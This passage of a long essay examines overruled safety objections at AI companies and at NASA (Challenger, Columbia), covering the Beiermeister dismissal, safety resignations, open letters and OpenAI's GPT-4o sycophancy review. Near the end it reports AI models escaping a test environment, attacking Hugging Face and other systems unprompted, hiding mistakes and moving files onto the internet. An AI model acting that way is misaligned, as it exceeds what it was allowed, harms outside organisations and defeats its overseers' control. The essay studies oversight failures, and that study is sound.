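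OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence (Landymore, *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*). The company's stated reason was that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she calls "absolutely false". OpenAI's statement praised her (Newser, *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'*, 2026), and the company said her dismissal was not due to any issue she had raised (TechSpot).

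All of these articles rely on one Wall Street Journal report from February, so they add almost no confirmation. That report used unnamed sources and a statement from Beiermeister. It is undisputed that she opposed the feature and that OpenAI later dismissed her, but the two sides disagree about why.

These accounts also don't suggest that Beiermeister took her objection outside the company. Anonymous sources described her opposition to adult mode, while her own quoted statement denied the discrimination allegation. She objected internally and lost her job, but the reason is disputed.

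OpenAI had aimed to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026, but in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Beiermeister was overruled in the sense that OpenAI was still pursuing the plan when it dismissed her. Her objections might have contributed to the later decision to shelve it. But OpenAI was also dropping other projects to concentrate on its main products, and it could have shelved this one for that reason alone.

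Her colleagues had to decide what her dismissal meant before they knew what would happen to the plan. In the opinion piece *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that everyone still at the company draws a lesson from how hard retaliation is to prove. This is plausible even if OpenAI properly investigated a real complaint and dismissed her only because of it. Confidentiality would probably keep the company from showing staff the evidence, and some would still conclude that dissent is dangerous, like the colleagues in Morrison and Milliken's promotion example.

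OpenAI could do more than deny a connection. For instance, it could let someone outside the chain of command review the dismissal of any employee who had recently opposed a release, and tell staff that the review had taken place. That would not convince everyone, but staff would have more than the company's word to go on.

### Departures that do not fit

Several prominent people left AI companies in the week the Journal reported Beiermeister's dismissal. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic with a public letter about pressure to set aside what mattered most. Two co-founders left xAI with friendly farewells, although Elon Musk suggested that he had pushed them out. Tech Brew treats these exits as part of one pattern, but none of the three men is known to have tried to stop a particular release. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over a specific product, advertisements in ChatGPT,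 but the article does not establish that she had first objected inside the company.

El Mahdi El Mhamdi complained of censorship and "premature deployment" when he resigned from Google in February 2023, but there is no record of him asking the company to hold back a launch. He had written a paper arguing that the largest AI models had unavoidable privacy and security weaknesses. Google's reviewers asked for substantial changes, but he refused and published it through his university instead. That dispute may have affected how he saw later launches.

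Counting all of these people as overruled objectors would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. It would also mix up two different reasons for leaving. Someone who has lost one argument may stay if the company handles the next one better, but someone who objects to the company's whole direction probably won't.

### Inside first, outside later

In the Bard, Bing, Copilot Designer and adult-mode cases, staff raised concerns inside the company before outsiders learned of them, as one would expect from people who want to fix a product and keep their jobs. Raising concerns internally first is also common elsewhere. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays awards to people whose information leads to successful enforcement. AIWI cites a 2021 report in which the Commission found that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to address the problem inside their organisation.

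That figure describes people who reported outside their companies, so it doesn't show how likely an overruled employee is to do so. Suppose 1,000 employees object internally and are overruled. Thirty of them later go to a regulator, as do ten people who never objected internally. Three-quarters of the people who went to the regulator had objected internally first, but only 3% of the overruled employees went to the regulator. The regulator knows about the 40 people who contacted it but has no list of the other 970 employees who were overruled.

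The AI cases also provide weaker evidence than they appear to that staff object internally and then take the same concern to outsiders. Jones is the only identifiable person in these cases who did both. At Google and Microsoft, the people who objected may not have been the ones who talked to reporters. For example, a colleague who never objected could have told the Times about the Bard evaluation.

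Journalists probably also favour stories in which an employee tried to raise the problem internally, because ignored emails make the source more credible and give the reporter documents to check. Employees who go straight to the press have less evidence to show, so they may be more common than published stories suggest.

These cases also give some indication of how quickly objections become public. Jones went public within about a month of starting his tests. The Times reported on the Bard evaluation less than three weeks after the launch, and the Post reported on the GPT-4o tests about two months after that launch. The early warnings about Bing took nearly eleven months to surface. For Bard, GPT-4o and Bing, the public heard about the objections only after the launch, too late for anyone to use them to argue for a delay.

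Adult mode is the exception, and the only release here that the company shelved. It is hard to conclude much from this, because Altman had announced the feature months in advance and critics could attack it without help from insiders. Still, an early announcement gives outsiders a chance to respond before the decision is final, and it lets an employee object without first revealing a secret.

All five disputes also involved consumer products, and most were about harms that an ordinary user might see. A reporter can type "car accident" into an image generator and look at the result. A claim that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon would be much harder to check, and the employee might have to disclose dangerous information to make it convincing. Objections about the most serious risks may therefore leave the least public evidence. GPT-4o is the only case here in which staff complained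 about tests for catastrophic risks, and even there the complaint that became public was about how long the tests took.

### Rates and retaliation

Even a complete list of news reports would give a misleading rate of dismissal for objectors. Microsoft laid off one group, OpenAI dismissed one individual, and Jones still had his job four months after he began testing, but these cases became public partly because of what happened to the people in them. The Journal would have had less of a story if Beiermeister had opposed adult mode and then returned from leave to work on something else.

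Jones and Microsoft's ethics team kept raising concerns, while some of Google's ethics staff said they saw no point in speaking up. These cases are too mixed to show whether staff usually object again after being overruled. AIWI asks companies to publish figures that would be better evidence, including how many employees leave after making a report.

Timing can't establish retaliation in cases like these either. Sayidali and colleagues say that OpenAI fired Beiermeister within weeks of her objection. But a head of product policy at a company that constantly launches products may object to something every month. If so, any dismissal, whatever the reason, would come within a month of an objection. Beiermeister may also have opposed adult mode for as long as the plan lasted, in which case a dismissal at almost any point that winter would have followed an objection.

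A dismissal soon after an objection would be more informative for someone like Jones, who was not employed to review image generators and had one main complaint. If Microsoft had dismissed him the day after his letter to the FTC, outsiders would have had good reason to suspect that the letter was the cause. To judge Beiermeister's dismissal, they would need to know when her colleague complained, who decided to dismiss her, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against executives who supported its launches.

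## Resignations, open letters and anonymous accounts

Beiermeister's colleagues could only guess why OpenAI had dismissed her. Other people have explained their departures at length, and groups of staff have published joint letters. These statements are good evidence of what worries people at AI companies, but weaker evidence about overruled objections, because most of the writers criticise a company's direction and few mention a launch they tried to stop.

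### Three people who left

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, according to The Indian Express. He resigned in the autumn of 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic that October, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argues that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, and criticises its reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear.

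Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes passages in which Robinson doesn't name a launch he tried to delay or anyone who refused him, so they don't show whether he was ever overruled. An acquaintance, Matias (2026), took the resignation to mean that Robinson had found the problem "too endemic to solve from the inside". That suggests Robinson had tried to solve it, but this is Matias's inference.

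His proposals also go well beyond any one decision. He wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and new science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes him as wanting to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws". If Robinson is right about the culture, winning an argument about one of twelve launches in three and a half years would have achieved little.

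OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was working more with external evaluators and improving its monitoring. This only partly answers Robinson. A company can pause after every incident and still depend on incidents to find out what is wrong, which is close to what he complained about.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention, but it had even less to do with a particular release. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were both "gambling with our lives". But he told Mills (2026), in the Axios interview *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He expected that to happen later, because companies under pressure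 to race have to cut corners. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that Coxon considered both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

Little evidence suggests that he had raised these concerns inside Anthropic, where he spent only four months. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he had no reputation for being vocal about safety, and that he stayed in pretraining after a friend argued that the work could be dangerous. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because, in his view, he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers say in private. He doesn't belong among the overruled objectors because he isn't known to have objected internally or been refused.

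Anthropic did not comment immediately, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Few chief executives would say this about someone who had just quit in protest, but it was probably easier for Amodei because Coxon had not asked him to withdraw or delay a product.

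Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 is closer to a case in which someone objects, is overruled and leaves. Leike co-led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership (Fortune, 2025), so he had raised his concerns with people who had the authority to act on them.

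Those concerns were about priorities and resources. Fortune later reported that OpenAI never gave Leike's team the 20% of its computing power that it had promised. If so, the company let down its safety staff over research, not over a launch date. Sam Altman publicly agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

People who leave may also have lost specific arguments that they don't mention, out of confidentiality or courtesy. Caitlin Kalinowski, who resigned from OpenAI amid controversy over its deal with the Pentagon, wrote that she had "deep respect" for Altman and the team, according to Gizmodo. A general complaint is therefore poor evidence of whether someone was overruled.

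### Colleagues who stayed and agreed

The response from Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic may be more informative than his resignation. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees were more worried the more senior they were. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes this open support from current staff as the main difference from earlier resignations.

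People at Anthropic could say alarming things about AI in public without resigning first. This is only weak evidence that staff could speak up safely, because Amodei had often said such things himself. An employee who wrote on X that Anthropic should cancel next week's launch would be taking a much larger risk.

Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that Hubinger considered the risk from present models low but worried about superintelligence that might arise once AI systems improve themselves. Someone can evidently think AI has a better than one in ten chance of killing everybody and still not object to the next model. A survey of how worried AI staff are about extinction would therefore be a poor measure of how many oppose particular releases.

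People who resign are not necessarily more worried than those who stay. Stanciuc suggests that Coxon and Hubinger both take the danger seriously but disagree about whether fear of less careful competitors is a good enough reason to keep working.

### Signing a letter

A joint letter lets staff speak without standing out. If hundreds of people sign, a company can hardly fire them all, and it can't easily treat their concern as one person's obsession. But signatories have to agree on a text, which usually means leaving out details that only some of them know.

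*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, had 13 signatories. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
2. To create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
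3. To support a culture of open criticism.
4. Not to retaliate against staff who share confidential information about risks publicly after other routes have failed.

Six people signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They apparently did not feel safe giving their names, even alongside a dozen other signatories.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the whistleblowers' group for offering few details. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, was no more specific in The Atlantic's *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now*, where he said the companies' behaviour was "really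 not in the public interest".

The signatories said that confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. This is plausible, though people with little to reveal could have said the same. The letter is better evidence that some staff distrusted the channels for raising concerns than that OpenAI had overruled any particular warning.

OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also set up a hotline for anonymous concerns. The hotline met at most part of the signatories' second request, because they also wanted reports to reach people outside the company.

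The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had many more signatories. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it when it appeared in July 2026, and Nolan puts the number at more than 1,300. The signatories argued that industry, government and society might need the option of taking more time to deal with new risks, and that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

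This letter had about a hundred times as many signatures as *Right to Warn*, but it is weaker evidence of dissent because signing alongside the chief executive isn't an act of defiance. The request was also compatible with carrying on as before, since its supporters wanted a means of slowing down but did not demand its immediate use. Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra. This did not break any promise in the letter, which shows that an employer may have to give up very little to agree with its staff.

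Signing a letter could make people more or less likely to report a specific problem. In the earlier numerical example, another internal report was worth −7 after an unexplained refusal, but a person who valued having done the right thing at 10 would still make it. If signing a letter has already satisfied that person's conscience, the 10 no longer counts and they stay silent. But a letter can also show staff how many colleagues agree with them. If that doubled the perceived chance of success from 0.08 to 0.16, the report would be worth +1 even without the 10. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger.

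Organisers of open letters could do more to protect the first people to sign. For example, they could keep signatures confidential until 100 current employees had signed, and publish nothing if fewer did. Employees would still have to trust the organisers, but they would not risk being one of only four signatories when the letter was published.

### More than two dozen unnamed sources

Some staff talk to a reporter instead of resigning or signing an open letter. Mills (2026), the journalist who had interviewed Coxon, published a second article, *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm*, in Axios on 24 November 2026. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told her that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain. Some researchers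 thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models.

Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. These employees expected to be overruled, but nobody had overruled them yet, at least on releasing these models. The companies were still holding the models back and debating whether to keep future ones for internal use.

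The public learned of objections to Bard, Bing and GPT-4o only after launch, when anyone could claim to have had doubts. Mills recorded employees' doubts about such a model before its release. If one of the companies later releases one, reporters can ask whether the safeguards or the employees' views have changed, or only the company's decision.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. It also pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a fair point, because employees who succeed in stopping a release might still have to work every day with the model they objected to.

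Anonymous sourcing supports some of these claims better than others. When a journalist knows her sources' identities and jobs, it is reasonable to believe that the debate is real. In the statements Mills quotes, neither company denied that staff had these doubts, which also supports the account.

The number of sources is a poor guide to how common the doubts are. Twenty-five sources might be 25 people who each examined a dangerous model, or five who did and 20 who heard about it from them. They might also all hold a view that most of their colleagues reject. Mills describes them as people familiar with the debates, which may include some who don't work at either company. "Many employees" may well be accurate, but the number of sources doesn't show what share of employees have doubts.

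Staff have good reasons to withhold their names. According to Platformer, OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, in 2024 for leaking. Mint reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for policy violations involving sensitive information. Neither report shows that these people had lost an argument about a release, but colleagues could conclude that talking to outsiders is dangerous.

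Anonymity also prevents a manager from giving the objecting employee a considerate explanation, which seemed to help a little in King's experiments. She might publish her reasons to everyone instead, but a general announcement is unlikely to answer one person's technical objection.

### Leaving in defeat and leaving to be heard

People may resign because they have given up on persuading the company, or because they think they can persuade more people from outside. Leike fits the first description better, since he argued with OpenAI's leaders and left when that did not work. Coxon appears to have hardly tried arguing internally, and if so, he can't have given up on it in the same way.

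Coxon doesn't seem to have left to gain influence either. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he at first decided only to leave, because he felt he could no longer be part of the work. Hindustan Times reports that he then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who helped spread his warning. Some critics see this as a coordinated campaign for regulation. Coxon's account is simpler and fits the known facts at least as well, though much of the evidence for it comes from him.

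Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* reports that he had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Hardly anyone outside noticed. When he left Anthropic, he posted an explanation that had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills. The public statement probably explains the difference in attention much more than the departure itself. He left two months too early to keep any of his Anthropic shares, which is good evidence that he meant what he said but not that he was right.

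The effect of Coxon's statement is harder to establish. Within days, the heads of rival AI companies had agreed that it was time to slow down, according to Hindustan Times. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and more than 1,000 employees had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Coxon thought the attack had made agreements between companies more achievable. His statement may have affected when the company heads agreed, but there is no evidence that any company cancelled or delayed a release because of it.

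Later resignations may also attract less notice. Robinson admits in his essay that resigning from OpenAI has become "something of a cliché". A tenth warning should add to the previous nine if the people giving them reached their views separately, but often they don't. Coxon says he took note when Kokotajlo and other safety staff left OpenAI, so his resignation is partly a response to theirs.

An objector who resigns also gives up the chance to influence later launches. Suppose an objector has an 8% chance of changing each decision, as in the earlier example after an unexplained refusal. Over twelve launches, the number Robinson worked on, the chance of changing at least one decision is 1 − 0.92¹², or about 63%, if the decisions are independent. The real chance is probably lower, because an executive who ignores an objector once is likely to do so again. Still, staying can be reasonable even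 for someone who expects to lose nearly every time.

Company records could help distinguish people who leave in defeat from those who leave mainly to reach the public. The first group should have a history of objections, perhaps with fewer shortly before they resign, while the second might have raised very few. Robinson could belong to either group, judging by what he has published.

### What the company loses

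When Robinson left, OpenAI lost someone who could compare its latest launch with the eleven before it, which matters if standards slip gradually. OpenAI's published safety reports contain some of this history, but probably not the arguments staff had while writing them.

A company can lose much of a team through resignations. Fortune (2024) named eight people who left after Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Kokotajlo told the magazine that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained. Some may have left for unrelated reasons, such as a better job, so these figures don't show how many left because their objections were overruled.

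Staff hired to replace those who resigned may be just as skilled but less willing to object. Platformer noted in 2024 that jobs at OpenAI were still highly sought after, but people who apply after a series of public resignations are probably less troubled by the company's direction than those who resigned.

A company may also be better off without an objector who is usually wrong or whom everyone has stopped listening to. Some staff who leave join organisations that can scrutinise the company. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He can criticise AI companies more freely there, but he can no longer object at a launch meeting.

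Companies could retain some of this knowledge with little effort by asking departing safety staff to list their overruled objections and the evidence that might have changed the outcome, then giving the list to their successors. The successors might disagree with most of it, but they would at least know which arguments to reopen before the next launch.

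## Reviews after something went wrong, and whether the organisation learned

Organisations rarely reopen an overruled objection until something goes wrong. Investigators can then question everyone who took part and read emails that would otherwise stay private. Two accidents at NASA, the US space agency, produced the fullest records of this kind, and in each the reader can follow a named engineer after the refusal. OpenAI has also publicly reviewed one of its own mistakes, and journalists have reconstructed part of another.

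### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings were meant to stop hot gas from escaping through the joints between sections of its booster rockets. The day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C). The engineers feared that cold, stiff rubber would not seal the joints quickly enough.

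The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening's conference call:

1. Thiokol's engineers presented their data, and Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.
2. George Hardy of NASA said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying.
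3. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about 30. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.
4. Four Thiokol managers reversed the recommendation, and NASA launched the next morning.

The objection was on record. Thiokol had sent NASA its recommendation in writing, and six months earlier Boisjoly had warned his managers in memos that "we stand in jeopardy of losing a flight", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reassessment of Role*.

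The engineers' objection to launching Challenger failed partly because the burden of proof moved. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a rocket was ready, but that night felt it had to show that the rocket would fail. Nobody could have shown that. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he had no data to do so. Soot had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F, which made the link with cold look weaker.

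Hardy would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company in effect had a veto, but its managers gave it up after NASA, an important customer, criticised their engineers' advice. Mason said NASA's remarks made little difference to him. A veto for reviewers at an AI company could fail in the same way if the people who hold it depend on whoever wants to launch.

The objection also never reached the officials who made the final decision to launch. Stanley Reinartz, a NASA project manager, told the director of his own centre about Thiokol's concerns that evening, but decided not to raise them with the managers of the whole shuttle programme, although his deputy thought he should. The commission concluded that the officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts.

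Thompson stopped arguing when he saw that he was not getting through. Boisjoly tried once more, with photographs of the soot, and then stopped too. He told the commission that managers were entitled to hear an engineer and then decide, and that he saw no point in doing more. He left the room "feeling badly defeated". He seems to have stopped out of respect for the managers' authority and a sense of futility, with little sign of fear, so a promise not to punish him would probably not have kept him talking.

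Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, went further and refused to sign the launch authorisation. His refusal had little effect because a colleague could sign instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Morton Thiokol Demotes Some Who Approved Shuttle Launch* reports that another manager, Joseph Kilminster, had to do so.

### What happened to the engineers

Boisjoly spoke up again within weeks, this time to the commission. He had about two hours to prepare for the first hearing, and the company's lawyers advised witnesses to answer only yes or no, according to his account in the Online Ethics Center's *Post-Disaster Treatment*. He, Thompson and McDonald ignored that advice, and he noticed tension with managers afterwards. He also describes being isolated in a hostile workplace while Thiokol redesigned the boosters.

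By May, Thiokol had moved him and McDonald to jobs without direct contact with NASA. McDonald said the company "just took my people away" and gave him more menial work (Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*). William Rogers, who chaired the commission, concluded that Thiokol had punished both men, according to *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers*, a Los Angeles Times opinion piece that agreed with him. The company attributed the transfers to a reorganisation, and its representatives told senators that it had not meant them as punishment (Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*). It also demoted some of the managers who had approved the launch.

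Boisjoly thought Thiokol had sidelined him because he testified. If he was right, the company tolerated engineers who objected and were overruled, but not those who then told investigators about it. Colleagues could have concluded that they could safely object in a meeting as long as they didn't describe it later. Being right did not protect the engineers, but it is hard to tell whether the company resented their testimony or their original objection, since the testimony would not have hurt it if they had not objected and been right.

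### The email Rodney Rocha did not send

On 16 January 2003, during the launch of the shuttle Columbia, a large piece of insulating foam struck its left wing. Engineers could not tell from the film how bad the damage was, and they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) counts three separate requests for images. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, stopped them, and NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. She had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, but never asked the engineers who were analysing the strike. On 1 February, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members.

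Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, was co-chair of the team that analysed the strike. He had sent its request through his own engineering division, which is partly why the shuttle's managers took it for something the engineers would like and not something they needed. These were his next steps, according to the Board's account, which Spaceflight Now reproduces:

- On 22 January he wrote an email that called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". It reminded its readers of NASA's own posters, which told staff to say so if something was not safe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it.
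- On 23 January Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the pictures by another route. He declined, because the same managers would still have to agree. She and a colleague passed on his concern anyway, and the answer was again no. That afternoon his team considered including a slide about the images in its presentation to managers, but dropped it.
- On 26 January two Boeing engineers told him that they were confident in their analysis, and he became more comfortable with it.
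- On 27 January he and several other engineers told a manager that they agreed there was no threat to the flight. They knew that most of the engineers involved still wanted the pictures.

Rocha told investigators that he did not send the email because he did not want to bypass the chain of command, and that he would defer to management's judgment. Other members of his team said they had expected ridicule if they contradicted their managers.

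Rocha later gave a somewhat different account. In his training slides, *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* (2011), he writes that the approach through mission operations was a second attempt, made at his request. The Board's version is probably more reliable, because it interviewed people within months and Rocha was writing eight years later. But Conte might also have understood a hesitant conversation differently from Rocha. If it is unclear whether an engineer objected once or twice even after such a close investigation, a survey that asks AI staff to remember how often they objected will contain errors too.

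Rocha accepted his team's conclusion while still wanting the evidence that could have overturned it, so his case also isn't clearly one of either silence or persuasion. He adds that people at NASA spoke of a "Rocha filter", meaning they thought he overstated problems. That reputation would have made every further objection easier to ignore.

Much of the failure came from a misunderstanding. The engineers took the refusal as a final answer to their request, but it was partly an answer to an earlier request from a different group. They then learned that they would need to show a "mandatory" need for images, and most could not say what that meant. To prove that they needed pictures, they had to know how bad the damage was, which they could not know without pictures. The Board criticised managers for making engineers prove that the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had felt obliged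 to do 17 years before.

The official minutes of the managers' meeting on 24 January do not mention the foam, although the team's findings came up there. Soon after the accident, NASA managers told reporters that an engineer's email about the worst case was ordinary "what-ifing", not a real concern that had failed to reach senior managers (Spaceflight Now's *'What-if' email explained; gear signal believed faulty* (2003)). An organisation that reviewed only its minutes and its managers' memories could easily have concluded that nobody had objected.

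### What NASA changed, and what faded

Rocha's slides list many changes that NASA made before shuttles flew again. The head of engineering at Rocha's centre joined the mission management team, which met every day of a flight. The team that analysed debris received detailed images and reported directly to the managers who needed its results. Engineers who disagreed could email senior managers, fill in an anonymous form, go to an independent technical authority or appeal as far as the head of the agency. NASA also prepared repair kits and a second shuttle for a rescue attempt, so managers could no longer say that nothing could be done about damage.

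The changes to the hardware and the meeting schedule seem to have lasted better than the changes in attitude. According to Rocha, managers were very willing to listen right after the accident, but by 2011 they invited dissent less often, and an engineer had to be "quite assertive" to be heard. He also saw a subtle return of the demand that engineers prove something unsafe. This is one person's impression, though he had more reason than most to notice these changes.

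The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected something like this. In its chapter on causes, it warned that an organisation's culture can survive a reorganisation and the replacement of key staff. It also said that resignations and transfers alone would not solve NASA's problems (Spaceflight Now).

In 2011, Rocha was still an engineer at the same NASA centre and was teaching the case to colleagues. This was a better outcome than the one Boisjoly described, although the slides do not cover how managers had treated Rocha in the meantime.

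### The GPT-4o update

No AI company has had an investigation like these, but OpenAI has published a fairly frank review of one launch. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, a model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of what rated well. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company thinks the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

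Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave the model to a small group of users, and both results looked good. Experts also spent time talking to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off. OpenAI considered holding back the update because of these doubts, but launched it because users had liked it. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

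In his blog post *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) concluded that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule the expert testers on the basis of automated tests and user trials. That is fair, but the testers' objection was much weaker than Boisjoly's. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI does not say that any of them asked it to stop the launch. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no pre-launch test for it, so nobody had a measurement to weigh against the good results.

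OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It promised to block launches based on human judgment even when user trials looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy and might let volunteers try some models early.

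The company also said publicly that it should have listened to the testers, an admission that none of King's students received. This ought to raise voice efficacy more than a polite refusal could. The review does not record whether the same people raised more concerns afterwards.

If OpenAI later delayed a launch because testers disliked the model's behaviour, despite good test scores, that would be good evidence that the changes lasted. An updated list of pre-launch tests would be weaker evidence, since a company can test for sycophancy and still launch whenever the result is borderline.

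This was also an unusually easy case to learn from. Millions of people could see the fault, it appeared within days, and OpenAI could undo the launch in about 24 hours. A company that learns from a mistake like this may still learn nothing from overruling a warning about a rare catastrophe, because the launch would usually pass without incident.

### The monitoring warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had a more serious failure in 2026. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. New York Times reporters Frenkel, Volz and Freedman saw the messages and describe them in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*. According to the full article, which DT Next republished,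 the employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

The executives did answer the objection, so it was not quite ignored, but their answer was about the schedule and apparently not about the risk. It gave the employees no reason to think they were wrong about the monitoring and didn't tell them what evidence would have justified a delay. The objection was about tests rather than a launch, but the executives overruled it because of the launch date.

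In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations without being instructed to. The Times counts about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to breach other organisations' systems, including US government websites, or did things such as hiding mistakes and moving files onto the open internet.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI paused some work on its models in August. In September, its new safeguards failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet, and the company paused training of its most advanced models. It then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because its researchers had raised security concerns.

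OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company took every security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognised "a need to move faster". In the statements the Times quotes, he does not dispute the emails or the executives' reply. (The Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies.)

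The two employees seem to have talked to the reporters directly, since the article attributes the lack of new measures to "the workers". If so, they objected inside the company, were overruled, and went to the press only after the attack. The earlier AI cases rarely show the same people objecting internally and later going to the press. According to the article, other OpenAI staff had also raised concerns about testing for months, and said that the company dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly. There is no public record of how the company has treated the two employees since.

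### Would better monitoring have stopped the attack?

OpenAI might have prevented the attack by listening, but only if several other things had also gone right.

The extra monitoring would have helped only if it had covered the test in which the attack began and detected the attack, and if someone had then recognised what it meant. The Times does not say which tests or models the employees had in mind. It is also far from certain that anyone would have recognised the attack, because in June OpenAI's responders had noticed suspicious activity but saw no need to stop the evaluation.

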